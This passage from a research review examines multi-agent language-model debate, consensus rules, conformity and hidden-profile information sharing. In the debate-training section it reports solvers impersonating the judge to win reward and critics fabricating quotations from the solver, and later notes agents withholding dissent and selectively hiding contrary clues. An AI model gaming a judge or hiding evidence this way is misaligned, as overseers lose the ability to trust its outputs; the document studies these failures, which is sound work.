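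The gain matters more than the final score, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The starting score was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Language models started with higher scores and benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's score rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

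A knowledge gap helps only if the judge can tell which claims to trust. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One agent proposed a solution, and a critic running the same model agreed or disagreed with it. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the judge's verdicts were better with the critic than with the proposer alone, by 7 to 16 points on a version of F1 that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight.

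In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but a designer can measure both conditions before using a critic. One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

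In the debates described in the post *When does debate help a weak judge*, the critic was free to agree, so the format was not purely competitive. The researchers accepted, in a reply to a reader, that it was closer to collaborative debate. It is similar to the selective critic, which works better than a critic required to object.

When a judge can't easily check a claim, style can influence the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories in which both sides used the same facts. In some versions, one side also used a rhetorical device, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The effect in ordinary debates may be smaller, because the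 researchers kept only versions that had already changed the verdict of at least one model judge.

### Rewards and instructions

Training can give debaters a real incentive to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early experiment, found that such training raised judges' accuracy by four percentage points. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it on a more capable model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model learned to play both a solver, which answered maths problems, and a critic, which argued that the solver was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder.

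When the researchers trained a solver without a critic, it learned to fool the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. So competition can improve answers even when the judge sees the whole problem, provided that pointing out a real mistake is a good way to win.

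The same experiment shows that an instruction may matter little when a reward conflicts with it. In some runs, the prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker by confirming correct solutions and raising only important flaws. The critic still became as adversarial as one told to attack, because it received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. Critics routinely fabricated quotations from the solver when the judge was weakened. Without a word limit, they won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless a designer restricts them.

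Rewarding debaters for informing the judge would avoid this conflict, but the designer must know the right answer. A competitive reward needs only the judge's verdict, so it can be used on problems without known answers, where supervision is hardest. Even when the answer is known, training a model to inform the judge is difficult. When the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, it improved only slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions itself.

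Prompting debaters to inform doesn't require an answer key. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, collaborative debates used about 15% more tokens than competitive ones.

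## Delayed consensus

Telling agents to object or to cooperate affects what they write once they are already talking. Delayed consensus instead restricts when a group may start talking, how much its members read, and when it may settle on an answer. The rule has three forms:

- Independent drafts: every agent commits to an answer before reading anyone else's.
- Partial exposure: agents read only part of what the others write.
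- Staged closing: the group can't settle on an answer until it has completed set stages, such as listing options and hearing objections.

All three methods aim to prevent premature consensus. The basic debate procedure starts with independent drafts but then shows every agent all of them. In systems where agents take turns from the start, only the first agent answers without seeing another agent's response. A fair test compares delayed consensus with a vote that uses as much compute, and with agents that revise just as often without reading each other's responses.

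The case for delay assumes that agents lose their independence if they see each other's answers early. A hypothetical example shows why that would matter. If three agents are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions and vote independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Suppose instead that the second and third agents read the first one's answer, and each copies it half the time and otherwise works out the question alone. Each agent is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 72.1% of the time, because the other two are now more likely to repeat the first agent's mistakes.

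Delaying consensus also achieves nothing if agents drop their own drafts as soon as they read each other's, because their differences are lost before the group can use them.

### What reading other answers does to a group

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared votes taken before and after two rounds of debate. Each group had three agents, each running GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model when working alone, and Mistral-7B was by far the weakest. The table shows five of the ten groups.

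| Accuracy before → after debate | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

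Across all ten groups, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every one on CommonsenseQA. Having more strong agents than weak ones did not prevent this. Two Llama agents and one Mistral lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points. The weaker Mistral agent can't explain all of that loss, since three Llama agents debating without a Mistral agent lost 3.4 to 4.4 points. Two GPT agents and one Mistral lost at most 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

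Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers that agents abandoned, and in many cases the number went up.

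Some of those agents might have changed their answers without seeing another agent's response. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates these random changes from conformity. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately and disagreed on 1,048, despite identical prompts and a temperature of zero. Each agent then reconsidered its answer from the same starting point under three conditions: reflecting alone, seeing only its peers' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

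Complete records for 1,040 questions gave 5,200 cases. In 3,277 of them (63%), the agent's answer was stable when it reflected alone. The strictest measure of conformity counts only these cases, so an agent that would have wavered anyway isn't counted as following its peers. A simple comparison of answers before and after debate also includes the other 37%, where it could mistake wavering for conformity. The unstable share would probably be smaller on questions where the agents had agreed from the start.

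In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used a similar control for whole groups. Ten agents running the same small model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each saw only its own previous answer. In the noise condition, each read reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without revealing the other agents' answers.

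On 100 hard MMLU questions with Qwen2.5-7B, the vote was right 66.7% of the time after self-correction, 65.0% after noise and 60.7% after debate. Debate used 2.8 times as many tokens as self-correction. On average, 90.1% of agents gave the most popular answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction.

These experiments also allow a more direct test of whether exposure destroys independence. Voting relies on agents making different mistakes, so its gain over the average agent's accuracy shows how much independence is left. The table compares voting accuracy with the average agent's accuracy for each model. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger and more awkward numbers.

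| | Alone: average agent | Alone: vote | Debate: average agent | Debate: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 54.0% | 61.0% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard MMLU | 62.2% | 66.7% | 59.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 32.2% | 41.0% | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard MMLU | 42.4% | 47.7% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 37.3% | 48.3% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard MMLU | 63.5% | 65.3% | 59.0% | 62.0% |

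In three of the six rows, the average agent was more accurate after debate than after revising alone, but the vote was less accurate after debate in every row. The two Llama differences in vote accuracy could be due to chance. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, voting added 7.0 points to the average agent's accuracy when agents worked alone and only 2.7 points when they debated. Reading their peers' responses improved the agents' individual answers but made them too similar for the vote to add much. This is good evidence for the premise, at least among small models.

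Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard is less informative because its agents had only 350 tokens for each answer. On the hard MMLU questions, the same limit had left 82% of its answers unusable until the researchers raised the limit.

Bertalanič and Fortuna partly blame voting itself. They point out that Qwen agents debating the hard MMLU questions corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and gave up only 12.9% of right ones, yet the group did worse than with self-correction. But about 60% of the answers were right, so there were more right answers to lose. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for a round of debate gives about 7.6% of all answers corrected and about 7.7% spoiled. Debate therefore doesn't make the average agent more accurate, and it reduces the variety of answers going into the vote.

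### Drafting alone

Collecting every agent's answer before the discussion starts is the form of delay that adds the least overhead. It requires no additional answers if the agents would have written one in the first round anyway, and they can all write at the same time.

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, measured what groups lose without this step. Their standard group had three agents running Llama 3 8B with different expert personas. The agents took turns, and the later speakers often just improved the first speaker's answer instead of proposing their own. The researchers tried two alternatives:

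- In All-Agents Drafting, every agent writes its own solution in the first round, and the discussion then continues as usual.
- In Collective Improvement, agents also start with their own solutions but never hold a conversation. In each later round they see only the solutions from the round before, write new ones, and eventually vote.

They also tried telling agents to be more critical, and letting them share their reasoning but not their final answers. The table shows results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Similarity compares the embeddings of the agents' final answers, and identical answers score 1.

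| | Change in accuracy | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discussion | | 0.888 |
| All-Agents Drafting | +3.3 points | 0.870 |
| Collective Improvement | +7.4 points | 0.845 |
| Critical instructions | +1.1 points | 0.843 |
| Reasoning shared, answers withheld | −6.4 points | 0.916 |

Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied answers. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because telling agents to be critical produced as much of it as Collective Improvement did, but hardly any gain. Differences that agents reach by working separately may help more than differences that a prompt demands, just as authentic dissent in people helps more than assigned dissent.

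The gain of 3.3 points is best read as the loss from leaving out independent drafts, since the basic debate procedure already includes them. (The paper's averages, 58.3% and 62.8%, imply a gain of 4.5 points.) Collective Improvement goes further by keeping agents from conversing at any stage. Both methods did better than a discussion in turns, but the researchers did not compare them with a vote on the first drafts, so the later rounds may have contributed little. The researchers also tested both methods only on StrategyQA.

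The same paper compares consensus and voting rules for ending a discussion. Under a consensus rule, agents state whether they agree with the previous message, and the discussion ends once more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agree, depending on the variant. Under a voting rule, agents talk for three rounds, then vote, and continue if the vote is tied. Consensus groups finished after 1.42 rounds on average and voting groups after 3.38.

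| Average score, Llama 3 8B | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The first three tests mainly require knowledge, and consensus led on them by an average of 2.8 points. The other three mainly require reasoning, and voting led on them by an average of 13.2 points. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks.

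The evidence for the advice about reasoning is weaker than the 13.2-point lead makes it look. Two thirds of that lead comes from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries on which the small model often failed to follow its instructions, both when working alone and under a consensus rule. The 70-billion-parameter version followed them, and the large gap disappeared. Nearly all of the rest comes from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and even there consensus did better on questions that the text does not answer. The two rules performed equally well on StrategyQA.

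These averages leave out approval voting, in which agents could support any number of answers. They supported so many that 59% of the discussions using this method ended without a decision.

Because the rule and the number of rounds changed together, a separate experiment tested the number of rounds. Three agents discussed StrategyQA questions for one to ten rounds and then voted. Accuracy fell slightly with more rounds, except for a jump at the tenth. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly.

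Delaying the decision gives agents more time to influence each other. In another test by Kaesberg and colleagues, agents that had seen the discussion were less likely to challenge its final answer than agents that saw only the answer, by 10% overall and 60% on StrategyQA. Right answers can also disappear as a debate goes on. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested ten Qwen agents on GSM-Hard and found that at least one had the right answer on 66.3% of problems after the first exchange and 64.5% after the second. When agents revised alone, the share reached 70.3%.

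### Reading only part of the discussion

Having each agent read fewer peers does not seem to be enough. Qwen agents that read two peers on GSM-Hard adopted the most common answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for agents that read nine. These rates probably include some agents that would have reached that answer alone. Groups whose agents read two, four or nine peers were never more accurate than those that used self-correction.

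What agents read may matter more than how much. Withholding the final answers backfired in the experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, since agents that exchanged only reasoning ended up more alike and less accurate. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, propose passing on the messages that disagree. Their method, diversity-aware retention, works as follows:

1. All the agents answer, and the harness finds the most common answer.
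2. A filter agent reads the responses and lists the ones that disagree most with each other and with the most common answer.
3. The harness passes on those responses word for word. If the filter selects none, it passes on all of them.
4. Each agent also sees the result of the vote and a score for how uncertain the model was about each response, and then answers again.

If two agents answer A and one answers B, the agents that chose A read only the argument for B. The agent that chose B would learn nothing new from its own answer, so it reads everything. This resembles Estornell and Liu's diversity pruning, but it selects with a language model rather than by comparing embeddings.

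| Average over six tasks, four agents | Ordinary debate | Vote | Diversity-aware retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.9% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The method beat the vote with all four models, by 1.1 to 5.9 points, but the comparison favours it. The vote used four answers, while two rounds of debate produce twelve and also require the filter. The researchers also report the better of the two rounds for the debate methods, a choice that requires knowing the right answers.

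Preserving disagreement may not account for most of the improvement over ordinary debate. On arithmetic and formal logic with the two Qwen models, ordinary debate averaged 45.6% and the full method 58.5%. With the filter reversed to keep similar answers, the method still averaged 54.8%. With the smallest model, the filter also passed on about 3.7 of every four messages. Showing agents the vote and the uncertainty scores probably explains part of the gain. The filter removed up to 32% of messages but made the debates 3% to 14% slower.

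Another way to limit exposure is to control when agents read each other's responses. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, kept the prompts and models fixed and varied only this. Three small models discussed 20 world events over two rounds and forecast how each event would affect US inflation. In one protocol, agents read what earlier speakers had written in the same round. In another, they read only the previous round. A third protocol added a judge, which ranked the agents after the first round and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second. In the fourth, agents did not read each other's responses.

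| | Variety of wording | Convergence of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading nobody | 0.717 | 0.325 |
| Reading the previous round | 0.640 | 0.359 |
| Reading the same round | 0.663 | 0.434 |
| Previous round, one agent silenced | 0.639 | 0.647 |

Variety of wording measures how few words the agents' responses have in common. Convergence measures how much the spread of their forecasts shrinks between rounds, from 0 (no shrinkage) to 1 (complete agreement).

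In Zargari Marandi's inflation-forecasting experiment, agents that read their peers used more similar words than agents that read nobody, but making them wait a round before reading had no significant effect on any measure. The forecasts of agents that read nobody also converged about as much as those of agents that read the previous round, partly because the convergence measure counts a chance narrowing of the forecasts but scores a chance widening as zero. Silencing an agent produced the most convergence, perhaps because removing one forecast can narrow the spread without any agent changing its forecast. Zargari Marandi did not compare the forecasts with actual inflation, so the experiment can't show whether any protocol made them more accurate.

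### Closing in stages

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, proposes the most elaborate version of delay, called Deliberative Collective Intelligence. Four agents take the roles of framing the problem, exploring ideas, challenging them and combining them. The group then has to complete these stages:

1. Each agent privately submits its view of the problem, its proposals and its concerns.
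2. The system merges duplicates into a short list of options.
3. Agents support or challenge each option. They may add a new one only before a cut-off.
4. They revise the options and drop any that are clearly worse than another.
5. They score the remaining options against explicit criteria.
6. The group closes if one option leads by a set margin, has enough support, or faces no serious objection. Otherwise it returns to stage 3.
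7. If no rounds are left, a fixed series of rules chooses the winner, starting with which option wins the most pairwise comparisons.

The final report includes the decision, the remaining objections, any dissenting views, and what would justify reopening the question. The procedure always ends, even without agreement. In Prakash's tests, the decision came from the fallback rules in 51% of sessions.

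Those tests used 45 tasks, including software design, policy analysis and a few routine decisions. All the agents ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a newer Gemini model scored the results from 1 to 10.

| | Quality | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8.84 | 3,809 |
| Best of four answers, chosen by a judge | 8.78 | 31,987 |
| Self-consistency | 8.65 | 21,249 |
| Staged deliberation | 8.24 | 237,565 |
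| Free debate | 7.75 | 9,458 |

Staged deliberation used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent and produced worse results. It did especially badly on routine decisions, scoring 5.39 compared with the single agent's 7.88. On the other 40 tasks, it beat free debate by 0.95 points but still trailed the single agent by about 0.4. It outscored the single agent only on a set of five tasks that required combining partial perspectives, by 9.56 to 9.25, which is weak evidence that staged deliberation might suit groups whose members hold different information.

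It is also unclear whether the stages improved the decisions. When Prakash replaced the staged closing with a fixed number of rounds of free discussion, the average score was 8.33, slightly higher than with the stages. That test covered only 25 tasks, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

The record of dissent is a more dependable benefit. Staged deliberation produced a minority report in 98% of sessions, while the alternatives produced none. An organisation that has to justify its decisions may value such a report, but it could also ask a single agent to write the best case against the agent's own recommendation. The single agent in these tests already named more risks than the group, 10.5 per task compared with 4.3.

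### Discussing without having to agree

Some groups never need to reach consensus. Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, simulated drones responding to disasters on a ten-by-ten grid, with one agent controlling each drone. The disasters could move or change in severity from round to round, and reports about them sometimes conflicted. In one version, the group had to agree on a single square, usually by a vote, and every drone went there. In the other, the agents still discussed where to go, but each chose its own destination.

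| | Share of disaster squares reached |
|---|---|
| Discussion, then separate choices | 95.2% |
| Separate choices without discussion | 84.3% |
| Random choices | 75.4% |
| Discussion, then one shared choice | 67.9% |
| Single agent | 62.8% |

Forced agreement did worse here than random movement, mainly because of the task. A square counts as reached if at least one drone goes there, so sending all the drones to the same square wastes most of them.

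The comparison with silent agents is more informative about the effect of discussion, because neither group had to agree. Talking raised coverage by 11 points. It let agents spread out deliberately, for example by checking one sector because the others were already heading to another. Coverage was highest when the drones' destinations differed moderately and fell when they bunched together or scattered too widely. In simulations of containing misinformation and contributing to a public good, agents also did better when they chose separately than when they were forced to agree.

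Many tasks need one joint action, such as choosing a patient's treatment plan or the final version of a software release. Even then, the designer doesn't have to tell the agents to agree, because a vote or a judge can make the decision if they still disagree after their discussion.

Agents that act jointly may also need to read more before they commit. *Worse Together*, for example, found that group food orders went better when agents could not order until they had read their messages. Working independently helps when agents are estimating the same fact, but it causes problems when their actions have to fit together.

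### Agreement as a guide to when to ask a human

A medical system might let its agents answer when they agree and refer the case to a doctor when they don't. This works only if disagreement is a sign that the answer may be wrong. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement is still such a sign after agents have consulted each other.

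Three agents with specialist personas separately analysed an exam question and voted. Another call to the model summarised their analyses in a few sentences. Each agent read the summary and voted again, and a final call gave the group's answer. The researchers ran this procedure with three models on 1,272 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 2,000 from a Vietnamese benchmark. The table shows the US results before and after consultation.

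| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 81.2% → 96.8% | 90.3% → 96.1% | 55.8% → 83.7% |
| Accuracy when unanimous | 89.9% → 84.5% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 79.9% → 70.9% |
| Unanimous and wrong, share of all questions | 8.2% → 15.0% | 5.4% → 7.7% | 11.2% → 24.3% |
| Value of agreement as a warning (AUROC) | 69.2 → 54.3 | 67.8 → 57.3 | 66.9 → 57.2 |

AUROC is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had less agreement than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 50. Low agreement was a moderately useful warning of a wrong answer before consultation and a very poor one afterwards.

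Suppose a clinic using Qwen3-32B sends a doctor the 20% of cases where the votes agree least. If it measures agreement before consultation, 10.2% of the remaining answers are wrong. Measuring it afterwards raises that to 15.5%, little better than the 16.7% error rate with no referrals.

On the US exam, consultation was 0.9 to 4.4 points less accurate than a vote among five independent samples, and it used 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens. On the Vietnamese questions, the two were about equally accurate.

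Agreement lost its value because agents adopted the majority's answer whether their own was right or wrong. Across the two exams, an agent outvoted two to one switched in 59% to 72% of cases when its own answer was right, and in 63% to 78% when it was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues then simulated the second vote under different rules. The AUROC was about 55 to 57 when right and wrong dissenters switched at the same rate, but stayed between 61 and 68 when only wrong dissenters switched, even though the votes ended up just as unanimous. Agreement reached by discussion can therefore still be informative, provided agents give up wrong answers much more readily than right ones.

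These agents had all committed to an answer before reading anything, but their independent drafts did not protect the group once the second vote replaced the first. On the Vietnamese questions, the warning also weakened when the three agents ran different models, and when they read each other's full analyses instead of the summary.

The simplest remedy is to save the first votes and use them to decide which cases to refer. This requires no extra model calls, because the system has already collected the votes. Skipping the consultation whenever the first votes were unanimous kept accuracy within 0.4 points of the full procedure and reduced the average number of model calls per question from nine to between 4.5 and 7.0.

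## Groups whose members hold different information

In most experiments so far, every agent had the same facts, which is why a vote usually did as well as a discussion. Voting can't replace discussion when each agent has only part of the evidence and the full evidence points to a different answer than each part does alone. Every agent then makes the same mistake, and more votes only repeat it. These agents also depend on each other more than those in Anthropic's 45-agent search for security flaws, where each agent could succeed without the others' findings. One agent that has every fact is a more useful baseline than a vote.

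### The hidden-profile task

Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, because no member can see the full merits of the best option. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrated the idea with eleven equally convincing facts about two options. In the example below, which uses their numbers with invented facts, three agents have to choose a project manager from candidates A and B.

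| Who knows the facts | Facts favouring A | Facts favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents | Ten years' experience | Good degree; strong interview; knows the software; lives nearby |
| Agent 1 only | Speaks the clients' language; finished the last project early | |
| Agent 2 only | Excellent references; trained as an engineer | |
| Agent 3 only | Low staff turnover; can start at once | |
| Total | 7 | 4 |

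Each of the three agents knows three facts in favour of A and the same four in favour of B, so without discussion all three vote for B. All the facts together favour A by seven to four. If each agent shares just one of its two private facts, every agent knows five facts for A and four for B, which is enough to favour A.

Stasser and Titus gave two reasons why a group might not get even that far. First, more members can bring up a shared fact than a private one. If each agent mentions any fact it knows with probability 0.3, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, compared with 0.3 for a private fact. Second, people tend to argue for the option they already prefer. Here they prefer B, so they are less likely to mention the private facts, which all favour A.

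In one experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When all the students read complete descriptions, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each student read only two of that candidate's eight good points, 18% did, although each group still had all eight between them. The seven groups that chose the best candidate in this condition each happened to include at least two members who had preferred that candidate from the start. Warning the students that others might have different information was not enough to prevent the poor choices.

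*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies that found the same pattern. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed.

Some of the difficulty human groups have comes from memory. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes list information overload and biased recall among the causes in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, and Stasser and Titus took back the descriptions before the discussion began, so participants had to rely on memory. A language model agent has its facts in its prompt throughout, so we might expect it to do better.

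### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile problems, to test groups of three or four agents who hold different information. In one problem, village leaders choose where to evacuate. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the route across the bridge.

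The researchers wrote three of the problems and adapted five from studies of people. GPT-4.1 generated 200 more, of which they kept 57. A problem qualified only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when they had every fact and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own.

| Share of agents choosing correctly | Before discussion | After discussion | With every fact, no discussion |
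|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, all problems | 8–22% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all problems | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1, three problems | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| People, three problems | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |

Discussion helped most models, but even the best scored 31 points lower after discussion than when it was given every fact. On the three problems that people also tried, discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. Stronger individual reasoning did not reliably help, since versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

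Because the problems were selected to make voting fail, the scores don't show how often hidden profiles arise in practice. The instructions also made sharing harder than necessary, because they limited each message to one or two sentences and didn't mention that other agents had different facts.

### Getting the facts into the discussion

Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 of the problems to find out whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them.

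| Accuracy | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Most of the failure came from not sharing.

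In the third row, agents exchange facts for two rounds. In each round, every agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. This works well when agents know only a few facts. In the sample problem that GPT-4.1 received as a template for the others, each agent has four shared facts and one private one, so an agent that shares up to four of its five facts is likely to include the private one. An agent with a hundred facts would have to be much better at judging which ones matter.

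Simpler changes helped less. On three problems, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Extending the discussion from 15 to 20 rounds lowered accuracy to 13.3%. Making one of the four agents adversarial raised GPT-4.1's score to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, so forcing disagreement does not reliably bring out hidden facts.

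Agents may also hide their disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which only a small minority starts with the right answer. An agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*, and having done so, it adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. Otherwise it states its own answer, which can lead agents to reconsider. Let *γ* be the net rate at which reconsidering turns wrong answers into right ones. Each round then multiplies the share of agents that privately hold the right answer by

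1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows only if (1 − *c*)*γ* is larger than *ca*, that is, if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55. With these values, a group can recover from a wrong majority if its agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, but not if they hide it 70% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine LLMs by asking agents for a private answer alongside each public one. As the model predicts, discussion helped less the further *c* rose above the threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced *c* and made discussion more useful. But forcing agents to state their private answers helped only one of four LLMs much, GPT-4o-mini. The other three were already giving their private answers publicly.

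Reasoning models adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also shared clues that supported their own answer and withheld clues that contradicted it. Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful.

This selective sharing is a good reason to have agents share facts before preferences. Independent first answers protect a group whose members have the same evidence, but in a hidden profile those answers are mostly wrong and give each agent a position to defend. Agents can still write separately before reading each other's messages, as long as they list facts instead of choosing an option. The exchange procedure's success supports this order only indirectly, because Li and colleagues did not test the order separately from the request for objections.

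### Believing the only agent who knows

A group can still choose wrongly after one agent shares a decisive fact if the other agents dismiss it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported hidden-profile tests in which groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as job applicants or properties. In groups running Mythos 5, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of 400 runs, compared with 17% to 36% of runs for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic describes performance as rising with the model's intelligence, but Mythos 5's large lead over the other models is more striking.

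A second experiment tested the opposite problem, trusting a source too much. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate at higher rates of lying, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Anthropic argues that no single level of trust can fix both problems, because more sceptical agents would resist the liar but also dismiss a lone agent with a decisive fact, while more trusting agents would listen to that agent but also believe the liar. This is plausible, but neither experiment varied how sceptical the agents were, so Anthropic did not measure the trade-off. Mythos 5 also did well on both tests, which suggests that a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

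The agent could detect the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report eventually contradicted an honest one. In a hidden profile, each private fact has only one source, so no other agent can contradict a false claim about it. A designer can make such claims checkable by giving important documents to two agents, or by having agents quote their documents and using the harness to verify the quotations. Either would let agents judge a claim by its evidence instead of by how many peers agree with it.

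### Choosing who speaks and what to ask

Consilience, a system by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tries to draw out private facts by choosing the next speaker and what to ask. It repeats four steps:

1. Each agent reports a probability for every option, and the harness averages the reports.
2. The harness measures the group's uncertainty, the disagreement between agents, how much the last message repeated, how much new evidence it added, and the length of the discussion. It also checks for premature consensus.
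3. A controller chooses a move. It can challenge the leading option, ask an agent to explain its disagreement, ask for a new fact, or invite a quiet agent to contribute evidence.
4. For the first two moves, the harness picks the agent whose probabilities differ most from the average. For the other two, it picks the agent that has spoken least.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the average probabilities, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1:

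−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*,

where *k* is the number of options. The premature consensus score is *p*(1 − *g*), where *p* is the average probability of the leading option and *g* is the new evidence in the last message, rated from 0 to 1. It applies only early in the discussion, when *p* is above 0.7 and *g* is below 0.3, and is otherwise zero. Suppose that the three agents choosing a manager put an average of 90% on B, and that the last message scored 0.1 for new evidence. Uncertainty is then 0.47 and the premature consensus score is 0.81. The simplest controller, which uses fixed thresholds, would challenge B.

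| Average over 12 models | HiddenBench | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| Agents speak in a fixed order | 26% | 50% |
| Consilience, simplest controller | 83% | 65% |
| Every agent has all the facts, no discussion | 70% | 37% |

The 57-point lead over a fixed order on HiddenBench overstates what the controller contributes. Babu and colleagues took the fixed-order scores from earlier work, in which agents didn't know that their facts were private. Consilience's prompts list each agent's private facts under a separate heading and include an instruction to share relevant evidence, which removes much of the difficulty. The lead was only 15 points on the travel problems, which the researchers generated themselves.

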